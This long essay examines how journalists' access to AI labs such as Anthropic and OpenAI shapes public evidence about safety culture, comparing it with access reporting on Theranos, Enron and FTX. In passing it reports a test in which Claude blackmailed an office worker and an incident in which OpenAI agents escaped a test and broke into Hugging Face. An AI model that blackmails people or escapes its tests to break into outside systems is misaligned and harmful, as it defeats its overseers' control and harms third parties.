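Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* reported from Anthropic in 2023. He spent weeks interviewing executives and engineers, and sat in on product teams' meetings before the launch of Claude 2, so he saw more of a release being prepared than most visitors do. But readers mainly remembered the mood he described. In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), Roose wrote that "dread was a dominant theme" and compared himself to a food writer at a trendy restaurant whose kitchen staff would talk only about food poisoning.

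Even if that article was accurate, it is now mainly of historical interest, because Anthropic has changed so much. *Machine Gods* (Roose and Newton, 2026) recalled a company of fewer than 200 people in a cramped office who obsessed over safety and treated business as an afterthought. By November 2026 Anthropic was a public company worth about $1 trillion, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described it as losing allies who had helped to create it.

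Matteo Wong's "Anthropic Is at War With Itself" (*The Atlantic*, January 2026) begins with a safety researcher telling Wong in a conference room that things are moving uncomfortably fast. Lewis-Kraus heard much the same from many people, which makes it more likely that the feeling is widespread. But the two reports are not fully independent, because both reporters were guests of the same company in the same period, and any reporter writing about AI's dangers would ask to meet safety researchers.

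Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has written about AI risk for years, visited Anthropic in October 2026, when it was about to sell shares to the public. A company about to go public has more reason than usual to want good coverage, and its lawyers have more reason to watch what employees tell reporters. Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the visit that month in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and credited the company with a safety culture that was "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate)". A lab can be more careful than its competitors and still fall short of what the danger requires, but a profile of a single company is poorly suited to establishing either point.

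Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), about Google DeepMind, relied on long conversations with its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. An author with such access can ask a leader to explain decisions going back more than a decade, which a visitor to the office cannot observe. But a founder has had years to reshape his account of events. Such a book is most useful for learning what Hassabis believes, and its account of past disputes needs support from the people who lost them.

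### Mood and belief outweigh decisions

Reporters' observations of AI labs can be sorted into the mood of the place, what people say they believe, the procedures they follow, and the decisions they make. The table does this for the two most detailed cases.

| | Hao at OpenAI | Lewis-Kraus at Anthropic | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | Competitiveness, secrecy and intense loyalty | Unease about the pace, and sadness at no longer writing code | Hardly, except by talking to many more people |
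| Stated belief | The charter, and a staff vote on when AGI will arrive | Opinions from "we should stop" to "these fears are ridiculous" | They can check that people hold the belief, but not that they act on it |
| Procedure | Expectations for each level of seniority | Biological-weapon trials with each new model | Yes, with documents or people who took part |
| Decision | Withholding GPT-2 and later releasing it | Holding Claude back in 2022 | The outcome is usually public, but the reasons seldom are |

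Journalists admitted to AI labs have mostly reported on employees' moods and stated beliefs. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) opens with an annual vote in which half the lab bet that AGI would probably arrive within 15 years. In two long interviews about his article, Lewis-Kraus repeatedly discussed how Anthropic's employees felt and what they thought. The only decision to hold back a model that he described had been made three years before his first visit. Neither he nor Hao appears to have watched managers decide whether a model was safe enough to release.

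Reporting on Anthropic's leadership follows the same pattern. A *Washington Post* article excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) described Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, leading the staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". The description helps show what the company wants its employees to believe, but an observer would also need to know what happened after a talk, such as whether anyone cited it when arguing for a delay.

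Journalists report more on employees' feelings than on decisions partly because feelings are easier to collect. Employees can describe their fears without revealing anything confidential, whereas an account of a disputed launch might expose trade secrets, embarrass a colleague or worry investors. Decisions are also infrequent and usually happen on floors that visitors cannot enter. Magazine readers also enjoy characters, and a sleepless researcher is more memorable than the form that someone must sign before a model's release, though the form may be better evidence of safety culture.

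### Whether anxious staff are good publicity

Many critics think AI companies benefit when their employees sound frightened. In their view, a worried researcher persuades readers that the product is immensely powerful and that conscientious people are in charge of it. The computer scientist Cal Newport suggested that Anthropic deserved a Nobel Prize in marketing, according to West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026). In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) contrasted the company's "pious claims" about averting an AI apocalypse with its trillion-dollar share sale.

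The reception of Roose's article gives the critics some support. He found dread almost everywhere, yet *Linkpost NY Times feature on Anthropic*, a forum post with extracts from the article, says the piece "comes across as positive". That is one reader's view, on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom share Anthropic's fears. Still, a company would not normally get favorable coverage because its staff talked constantly about the harm their product could do.

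Lewis-Kraus disagreed about the blackmail experiment. He told Fresh Air that Anthropic deserved applause for publishing it, because the result could hurt the company's business with customers who will have Claude reading their email. He is partly right, since a purely cynical company would probably prefer a scare that did not involve its own product blackmailing an office worker. But the harm to its business is uncertain, because the story is also publicity for Claude's abilities, and the employee's remark about policymakers shows that Anthropic expected to gain something from it.

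Another criticism is that reporters come to see the machines as their hosts do. Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* called Lewis-Kraus's profile good, entertaining and cleverly structured, but mocked the habit of finding a mind in a computer that is doing what someone told it to do. Lewis-Kraus began his reporting unconvinced that language models could handle the more ambiguous parts of human culture, and finished much less sure of his doubts. That change could be capture, or it could be what happens when someone studies a fast-improving technology for months, and nothing about the visits themselves can settle which.

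The best defence of these profiles is that they contain details other people can test. The critic who rebuilt the blackmail scenario did not have to trust anyone's sincerity. A former OpenAI employee could confirm or deny what the company expected at each level of seniority, and an evaluator could ask to see the results of the biology trials. Nobody can test dread this way, and employees may sincerely feel it at a lab that releases its models on schedule anyway. Readers can therefore set aside how worried people sounded without accusing them of pretending.

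### Which labs let reporters in

Anthropic has recently been the most open to this kind of reporting. It admitted Roose, Wong, Lewis-Kraus and Piper within about three years. OpenAI let Hao in when it was small, and in 2023 it cooperated with long profiles by Ross Andersen in *The Atlantic* and Steven Levy in *Wired*. Google has admitted journalists for longer. About a decade ago, Lewis-Kraus spent roughly a week a month for nine months at Google Brain, one of its AI research groups, and Hassabis later cooperated with Mallaby. No comparable profile of safety work at xAI, Meta or the leading Chinese labs seems to exist. Those companies may have refused access, or reporters may not have asked for it.

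As a result, the public knows a lot about how Anthropic's employees feel and almost nothing about how employees at several rivals feel. Ranking the companies on this evidence would be unreliable, because Anthropic may get credit for worries that people elsewhere share.

Lewis-Kraus's guess that Google and OpenAI contain the same range of opinion would be fairly easy to test. One reporter could visit each lab the same number of times, request interviews with the same kinds of employees, and ask them the same questions about the last model that somebody wanted to delay. Magazines have little incentive to commission this, because a profile of one strange company makes a better story than a comparison of three. Each company would also have to agree to the visits knowing that it might rank last.

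## Reporting from leaks, former staff and court records

Much of what the public knows about conflict inside AI labs came from people who had no permission to talk about it. These people and the reporters and lawyers who question them, rather than the companies, choose what is revealed. OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 is a useful test of how much their accounts add, because two magazines had published long profiles of the company, with its cooperation, months earlier.

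### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Ross Andersen's profile appeared in *The Atlantic* in July 2023, and Steven Levy's in *Wired* in September. Levy explained that a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's business, and mentioned a clause that would reopen the company's financial arrangements if it ever built AGI. Andersen began with Altman describing a dangerous AI that OpenAI had built and would never release. He also interviewed Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member. Neither article gave readers any reason to think that directors distrusted Altman.

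On 17 November the board fired Altman, alleging that he was "not consistently candid" in his communications. For a few days it seemed that nearly all the staff might leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and by 22 November Altman had his job back.

Karen Hao, who had visited OpenAI in 2019, and Charlie Warzel interviewed ten current and former employees for an account published in *The Atlantic* two days after the dismissal. Hao told Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, that some people had joined the company to build products and others because they believed the nonprofit could stop commercial work if it became dangerous. ChatGPT divided the two groups. The first saw how much money the technology could make, while the second saw 100 million people using it in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and wanted to slow down. The split eventually reached the company's leaders.

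This was direct evidence about safety culture that the profiles had missed. But the ten employees could not explain the board's decision. Hao told Hendrix that she had "absolutely no idea" why the directors had acted, whether Sutskever had started the effort or only delivered the message, or who was behind the stories leaking to the press. Ordinary staff can describe a company-wide quarrel, but they know little about a decision a handful of people made in private.

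In *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey reported that Altman told directors an internal safety panel had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. Anyone with the panel's records could check how many it approved.

The other main source is Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission, which went to trial in spring 2026. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors, which accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened. If so, he was already considering it when Andersen interviewed him for *The Atlantic*. Sutskever had his own reasons to keep quiet, so no press officer needed to hide it.

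The comparison still makes the leaks look somewhat more useful than they were. Reporters without OpenAI's cooperation had not warned of the dismissal either, and many sources talked only once the company seemed about to collapse. Unauthorized reporting did better at explaining the conflict afterwards, but the details took about 18 months to appear in the books and almost two years to appear in the deposition.

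Court records also have gaps. Musk owned a rival AI company, and his lawyers were looking for broken promises about the nonprofit, so they had little reason to ask how well OpenAI's safety reviews normally worked. OpenAI's lawyers could respond with their own documents and questions for witnesses, a process that usually exposes some material unwelcome to each side. But the lawyers probably didn't ask questions that helped neither side. The Challenger commission, by contrast, could demand documents whether or not they supported anyone's case.

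### What sources risk by talking

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that forbade them ever to criticize the company or to mention that the agreements existed. People who refused risked losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which for many was worth far more than their savings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, refused to sign and expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth.

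Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in *Vox* in May. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity, but *Vox* then published company documents with his signature that contained such a provision. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and within about a week it released most former employees from the agreements. Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said people who had signed them could say so, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

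The silence of former OpenAI staff before that May is therefore almost no evidence that they were satisfied. Those who spoke anyway, as Kokotajlo was prepared to do, had something to lose, which is evidence that they were sincere, but they could still have been wrong about what happened.

Confidentiality agreements remain in force and cover most of what an observer would want to know about decisions. Research staff also need permission to publish. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could say about the risks of AGI. Two months later Miles Brundage, who had led a team preparing for AGI, resigned and complained of growing limits on his published research, as Fortune (2024) reported. Both men described their own experience, so the accounts support each other, but they worked on related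 subjects and may have dealt with the same few reviewers.

People who want another job in AI have a further reason for caution, because there are few frontier labs and a reputation for leaking would worry all of them. Dismissal is the most obvious danger. In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers. He also said the company had told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written a memo about its security.

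### The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026

A similar dispute began on 1 October 2026, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. That July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that work on their own for long periods, had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine its records of the attack. Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation.

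The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The table summarizes their account.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the investigation | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its rules for such an investigation |
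| Balesni | Testing models, and persuading labs to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything, consulted his managers and never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Helping to run a programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | She accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

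All three also denied giving *The Information* the material for an article about OpenAI's Astra model. They pointed out that the article had damaged their efforts to agree on limits with other labs.

OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement quoted in CBS News's *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), the company said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), it said it had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. It said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and it praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas. It also said it agreed with their recommendations, including admitting outside evaluators and keeping models easy to monitor.

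These versions are hard to decide between because OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation. It may have decent reasons, such as the privacy of the people involved or the risk of a lawsuit. What the company alleges is also somewhat unclear. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. But the company told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator, which seems to imply that this work was part of it.

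METR presumably still has the messages Korbak sent it, so OpenAI does not hold the only copy of the evidence. METR declined to comment to NPR. It may have had nothing useful to add, but an evaluator that needs a lab's cooperation also has a reason to stay out of the lab's disputes.

The most informative check would be to compare these cases with how OpenAI treats similar breaches elsewhere in the company. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so a strict rule about sharing information will affect them more even if managers apply it fairly. The researchers' suspicion would look much stronger if salespeople or engineers who mishandled comparable material kept their jobs, while OpenAI's account would look much stronger if those employees also lost their jobs.

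The letter's other main claim is that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The three researchers no longer worked at OpenAI when they wrote this, so they must have relied partly on what friends told them, and they named nobody. But the claim is plausible whichever side is right about the dismissals. If a company fires three people without explaining which act it considered unacceptable, their colleagues may avoid anything that resembles what the three were doing. This fear would be bad for safety even if every dismissal was justified.

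The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to shut evaluators out. So far it has not, and in November it signed agreements with evaluators. That counts a little in the company's favour, although the publicity had made it much harder to withdraw.

### People who resigned in public

Unlike an anonymous leak, a public resignation lets readers know who is speaking and what that person was in a position to see. Jan Leike, who with Sutskever led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. The first complaint is a judgement, but OpenAI's records could confirm or refute the second. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, so he soon had a stake in how the two companies compared.

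David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October 2026 and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Few people would have known better than Robinson what the published reports left out, but a single example of managers removing a worrying result would be stronger evidence than the word "broken".

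Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows how others can change the meaning of a warning. So8res (2026), a critic of the company, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that Dario Amodei told a television interviewer that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic, and that Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. Amodei's reading had some basis, because NPR reported that the attack by OpenAI's agents had contributed to Coxon's decision. But Coxon is the better authority on his own views, and in November he joined a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters. An anonymous source who felt misrepresented could not have corrected the record so easily.

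People who leave also differ from those who stay. Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI and that only about 16 remained in August 2024. Suppose all 14 who left had lost confidence in the company and all 16 who stayed had not. A reporter who interviewed only the leavers would find unanimous distrust in a group that was almost evenly divided. The real division is unknown. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he could not speak for everyone who had left. He also had friends still working on AGI safety at OpenAI, and said that some who remained had moved to teams where they could do similar research.

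Employees who stay have their own reasons to sound content, including their salaries and shares, so their public criticism is useful evidence. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. A few resignations would be much weaker evidence that worry about the pace was common among staff who had stayed. Like the profiles, though, the letter is evidence of beliefs and not of decisions.

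### The staff-sourced reports of November 2026

Late that autumn, three news organizations published long articles about how employees saw the labs. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, had the most sources. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates, some outside the two companies, said many employees no longer thought the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted their employers to stop training new ones. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

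Two dozen sources is a large number for a news report, but a small fraction of the companies' employees. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000, so even if all the sources had worked there, they would have been about 0.5% of its staff. However, probably few of those employees had used the unreleased models, and the sources may have been a sizeable share of those who had. Mills did not say how many sources came from each company, so readers cannot use the article to compare Anthropic with OpenAI.

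Both companies replied in the article. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the first stage of training a recent model in order to improve security.

Six days later Amodei published an essay announcing that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. PBS News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a training delay of at least six weeks. The essay is good evidence for Mills's account of a debate over whether to release such models, at least at Anthropic. It does not confirm how many employees were alarmed, or that executives had lost touch. If anything,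 the pause counts against the complaint that executives had lost touch, unless the complaints helped bring it about.

Nolan, writing in *Fortune* on 28 November, relied on three former employees and two people familiar with Anthropic, who said the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five people's accounts cannot establish this for a company of that size. The former employees could help show what had changed while they were there, but they could not have seen what happened after they left. Nolan also quoted named critics, including Steven Adler, who said that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Because Adler used to work at OpenAI, his remark is evidence of Anthropic's reputation among researchers but only weak evidence of what goes on inside the company. Anthropic told Nolan that it still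 put safety and humans at the centre of its work.

The *Washington Post* article about Amodei's memos and staff talks, which Slashdot excerpted, is harder to classify. Details such as the employees' nickname for the talks must have come from people who worked there or knew employees, but those people may have had the company's permission to talk. Whether they did would matter more if the article had described a dispute over a release, because the company would then have had a reason to offer its own version.

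### A memoir of early Anthropic

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) covers October 2022 to May 2023. Ivan Vendrov is unusually frank about the account's limits. He had a junior role, wrote down very little at the time, gives the gist of conversations instead of exact words, and changed identifying details. He warns that he remembered emotional moments best and could describe them without breaking the spirit of his confidentiality agreements.

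The memoir, like the magazine profiles, reveals more about moods than about decisions. He describes worrying at two in the morning that Anthropic was building "traumatized bureaucrats", and recalls that a co-founder objected to a visit from a sushi chef because staff were not there to get rich. When someone said at lunch that they were all there because they feared that AI might destroy humanity, a teammate replied that some of them just wanted to build cool things. These scenes suggest that the staff were less uniform than the company's image, but they do not show which of these people got their way.

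Vendrov recalls that by November 2022, managers at Anthropic had mostly settled on uses such as automating customer support, so that the company could earn money and train bigger models. Anthropic's founders have said that when they held Claude back that summer, they were not sure they wanted to sell anything. Both accounts may be accurate, because plans can change in a few months. But if Vendrov has the month right, Anthropic had commercial plans before ChatGPT's success at the end of November gave it a new reason to hurry. Internal planning documents from that autumn would settle the timing.

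Vendrov also remembers the leaders as very responsive to criticism. This praise deserves more weight than it would from a recruiter, because he was unhappy there and doubted that the work mattered. Some of his other lines come from a journal he kept at the time, so they are more reliable than dialogue he reconstructed more than three years later. He hopes that former colleagues and people at other labs will add their own memories. If several did so without comparing notes first, readers could see which episodes more than one person remembered.

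### Counting independent sources

Agreement between accounts means much less if they share an origin. Suppose a claim about a lab starts with a 50% probability, and each first-hand account is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One account raises the claim's probability to 75%, two independent ones to 90% and three to 96%. If the second and third people only heard the story from the first, the probability stays at 75% no matter how many newspapers print it.

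The accusations against Altman in 2023 came from fewer sources than they seemed to. Sutskever testified that most of the screenshots in his memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of her claims with the people they concerned. Her account could therefore reach readers through the memo, the directors who read it and books that drew on interviews with those directors. The screenshots were more than hearsay because they preserved messages from the time, but Murati had chosen which ones to pass on.

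Later commentary sometimes made the board's case sound stronger. Lawfare argued that the departures of Sutskever and Leike in 2024 made it harder to dismiss the board's action as ordinary corporate politics. It also described the directors as doubting that Altman would share information relevant to safety, which is more specific than their original statement. Sutskever was one of those directors, so his departure did not add a new witness, but Leike added an account of what had happened to his own team.

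The October 2026 dismissals received wide coverage, but nearly all of it relied on the researchers' letter and posts and on OpenAI's statements. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) and the reports by AFP and CBS quoted much the same material. OpenAI gave NPR some further comments and an internal memo, but none of the three researchers responded to NPR's interview requests. Reading several of these reports therefore revealed little more about why OpenAI fired the researchers than reading one.

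Reporters who work without a company's cooperation still depend on their sources. A journalist admitted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* to feeling naturally sympathetic to insiders who warn of problems that have not happened yet. A reporter may also need the same insider for the next story, and so hesitate to press for the weak points in this one. This is also a form of access journalism, in which the reporter depends on access to an employee rather than to the company. An editor can reduce the danger by asking someone who attended the same meeting as the source, and disagrees with them, to describe what happened.

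Nearly all of these leaks, resignations and lawsuits concern OpenAI and Anthropic. Far less has emerged from these sources about safety work at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the leading Chinese labs. Employees at those labs may have had less to complain about, or they may have had fewer press contacts and more to fear from talking.

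## Access reporting at Theranos, Enron and FTX

Outsiders still cannot check most of what reporters have written about how carefully OpenAI and Anthropic work, but they can check the coverage of three companies that collapsed in scandal. The blood-testing company Theranos, the energy trader Enron and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX all welcomed admiring coverage, and trials and bankruptcy proceedings later revealed much of what it had missed.

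### Four days at Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at 19, and claimed that its machines could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. *This CEO is out for blood* (Parloff, 2014), a *Fortune* cover story, described four days at the company. Roger Parloff interviewed Holmes at length, toured a factory and had his finger pricked at a Walgreens pharmacy. The article reported that Theranos offered more than 200 tests without a syringe and bought no analyzers from other manufacturers.

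Both statements were false. The United States (2023) said in its brief opposing Holmes's appeal that Theranos never used its own device for more than 12 types of test. The company ran most of the tests it sold on commercial machines.

Parloff toured the headquarters but did not see the clinical laboratory, where those machines were, according to *Today, a jury got to hear Elizabeth Holmes' lies for themselves* (2021). Holmes would not explain how Theranos's own analyzers worked or let *Fortune* photograph them, saying they were trade secrets. She showed Parloff what looked like validation studies for scores of tests, but he later admitted he lacked the expertise to assess them.

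The article also relied on prominent admirers. Henry Kissinger and General James Mattis sat on the company's board, and Channing Robertson, Holmes's former professor, worked there. Mattis later testified that Holmes had told him what to say to reporters, according to Air Mail's *A Lack of Intelligence*. Theranos had invited the surgeon David Helfet to join its medical advisory board and had supplied the data that changed his mind after he first suspected "snake oil and mirrors." His initial doubt made him sound more independent than the others. Most of what these admirers knew about the technology came from Holmes, so adding more of them did little to strengthen the case.

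Holmes also tried to influence the wording. She emailed Parloff to suggest calling the machines "analyzers" rather than a "device", and she talked about future stories she hoped to tell with him. The article never called a Theranos machine a device. Parloff may have traded the wording for exclusives, as the court report concluded, or he may simply have thought "analyzer" was accurate.

The clearest warning came when Parloff asked Holmes why some customers who came for a finger prick reportedly had to have blood drawn from the arm instead. She said this helped the company cope with volume, but he couldn't see how. When he asked again, he was told only that his question was getting into trade secrets. In *How Theranos Misled Me*, Parloff (2015) called this a "great, flapping red flag" and regretted leaving the exchanges out of his original story. The refusal was suspicious because Theranos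 could have said how many tests ran on its own machines without explaining how the machines worked. An AI lab could similarly say how many of its last ten launches were delayed by a safety objection without revealing anything about its models.

In 2015 Parloff thought Holmes had intentionally misled him but had not lied. Theranos denied misleading him, insisting in *Letter to the Editor* (Buchanan and Task, 2015) that it had been honest and transparent with him. His roughly ten hours of recordings became some of the strongest evidence against Holmes. Jurors heard her say "we can do all those tests" about the full range that conventional laboratories offered. According to Courthouse News, her lawyer suggested that Parloff had checked too little and that Holmes might have been protecting intellectual property. The jury convicted her of defrauding investors, including some to whom she had sent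 the *Fortune* article, and acquitted her of defrauding patients.

### A vague answer in print

Ken Auletta profiled Holmes in *The New Yorker* in December 2014. Like Parloff, he interviewed her, but he showed readers how little she had explained. In a passage quoted in Telecare Aware's *The Theranos Story, ch. 19*, he called her description of the process "comically vague". She had told him that in one step "a chemistry is performed".

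Auletta also asked for evidence of independent audits. According to MedCity News' *The New Yorker on the promise, the secrecy and the challenges*, Holmes mentioned "tens" of audits and outside comparisons, including some by hospitals and drug companies that did business with Theranos, and a pilot study that she had co-written. Auletta reported that the company had published little peer-reviewed data, and quoted a former Food and Drug Administration official who was troubled by the company's secrecy. Telecare Aware wrote that the magazine's editor should have sent the profile back and told him to dig deeper. The complaint is reasonable, because Auletta had identified the central problem but did not resolve it.

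But the doubts he printed had an effect. Adam Clapper, a pathologist who wrote a blog, read the profile, declared himself sceptical and contacted John Carreyrou, a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*. Carreyrou later said he almost certainly would not have investigated otherwise, according to Dark Daily. Most readers could not have told whether Holmes was being evasive or simplifying for them, but a pathologist knew what a proper answer would sound like. Reporters without technical training who visit AI labs could help specialists in the same way, by printing a company's exact answer about what test result would block a release, even if they can't judge it themselves.

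### Carreyrou's former employees

Holmes declined Carreyrou's interview requests for more than five months. *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (Carreyrou, 2015) drew instead on four former employees, internal emails, doctors and patients. One former senior employee said that in December 2014 Theranos routinely used its own device, the Edison, for only 15 tests. The company did about 60 more by diluting small samples and running them on conventional machines, and about 130 with blood drawn from the arm. Together these methods account for the long menu of about 205 tests that Parloff had taken as a sign of what the Edison could do.

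The emails showed how managers treated a warning. Regulators require laboratories to analyse samples sent by an outside body, to show that their results are accurate. In early 2014 Theranos staff tested some of these samples on both its Edison machines and other companies' machines, and the results differed. When an employee asked which results to report, the company's president, Sunny Balwani, replied that the samples should never have run on Edisons. Former employees said he ordered them to report only the results from the other machines. An observer of safety culture would want this kind of evidence, which shows an employee raising a problem and a named manager deciding what to do about it.

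Theranos dismissed the sources as anonymous and disgruntled. A former employee's grudge could not have changed the emails, or the results of patients whom another laboratory had retested. The figure of 15 tests was slightly higher than the prosecutors' 12, and far closer to it than 200 was. Theranos replied that it had performed more than 80 tests by finger prick, nearly all with "proprietary technologies". It may have reached that total by adding the 60 tests on diluted samples to the 15, which makes 75. If so, the total was roughly right but was little evidence of what the device could do.

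Working for a better publication does not fully explain why Carreyrou's reporting differed from that of Holmes's admirers. He told Michigan Public, in *Reporter John Carreyrou On The 'Bad Blood' Of Theranos* (2018), that his own newspaper had published an early interview by an opinion writer who took Holmes's claims at face value. After Parloff's cover story, other journalists went to the headquarters and produced similar profiles, according to a *Washington Post* article quoted in *The Fortune cover that may lead to a guilty verdict* (Roush, 2021).

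More access of the same kind would probably not have helped reporters. Theranos invited important guests to watch a machine that seemed to be testing their blood. The appeals court that upheld Holmes's conviction described how the machine ran a "null protocol" while staff secretly tested some of the samples on other companies' equipment (opinion reprinted in *Appendix*, 2026). The U.S. government also said that in 2013 Holmes sent regulators along a route that included only third-party machines. An unannounced federal inspection in late 2015 found problems that put patients' health in "immediate jeopardy".

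### Enron's own accounts

Enron was a Houston energy trading company that *Fortune* had for years called the most innovative in the country, as The Nation's *Enron, the Media and the New Economy* recalled. Visitors could see its impressive headquarters but not the debts and losses hidden in partnerships, some of which its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran himself. Former employees later said that in 1998 managers had them pose as busy sales staff to impress visiting Wall Street analysts.

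Enron's public documents contained warning signs. Its reported earnings were rising quickly while its cash flow was not, and its filings made obscure references to deals with its own senior officers. According to Scott Sherman's *Enron*, hedge-fund manager James Chanos noticed these references in October 2000, bet against the shares in November, and alerted Bethany McLean of *Fortune* in February 2001.

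McLean (2001), in *Is Enron overpriced?*, asked, "How exactly does Enron make its money?" Kurtz (2002), in *The Enron Story That Waited To Be Told*, recounted that while she was still reporting, the chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, called her unethical and hung up on her. The chairman complained to her managing editor, and Fastow flew to New York to reassure the magazine. Enron's press office urged McLean to visit Houston, where it said everything would become clear. *Fortune* still published the article in March 2001.

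Chanos stood to profit if Enron's share price fell, so he had as strong an interest in the story as any press officer. McLean did not have to trust him, because she could check what he told her against Enron's filings. Her article questioned the share price but did not accuse the company of fraud. In October 2001 Enron announced a large loss, in November it admitted overstating its profits for years, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

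Enron's accounts misled investors but were still useful, because figures that should have moved together did not. A reader of an AI lab's publications could look for similar mismatches. If a lab says it tests every model for months but releases a new one every few weeks, it should be able to explain how both can be true.

Rampton called McLean virtually the only American journalist who dared to write about Enron's finances before November 2001. That exaggerates a little, since Nieman Reports' *Looking for Answers in the Enron Story* cites a sceptical article in *U.S. News & World Report* from June 2001. The Nieman article also suggests that such articles were rare because journalists take pride in finding answers, and McLean had to publish a question she could not answer.

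### Michael Lewis and Sam Bankman-Fried

Michael Lewis, who wrote *The Big Short*, had much longer access than Parloff. He had been following Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, for about a year when the exchange collapsed in November 2022, and he kept visiting Bankman-Fried after the founder's arrest. FTX held customers' money for trading cryptocurrencies, and Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, had secretly taken billions of dollars of it.

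Lewis did not discover this. On 2 November the news site CoinDesk reported on a leaked balance sheet showing that much of Alameda's wealth was in a token FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy nine days after the article.

Lewis's *Going Infinite* (2023) still adds valuable evidence about how Bankman-Fried treated risk. It recounts how, in 2018, Alameda lost track of tokens worth millions of dollars. Senior colleagues wanted to stop trading until they found them, but Bankman-Fried refused, and about half the staff left. The tokens later turned up, which may have persuaded him that the people who worried had been wrong. He also told Lewis that he saw little need for a chief financial officer because he already knew how much money there was, which was a serious warning from someone responsible for other people's deposits.

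Many reviewers thought Lewis had grown too fond of his subject. Shortly before publication he told *60 Minutes* that FTX had been a great business and would still be making money if customers had not rushed to withdraw. Bankman-Fried's trial began the week the book came out. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that he had directed her to use customers' money and that she had prepared several versions of a balance sheet to hide this from lenders. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts.

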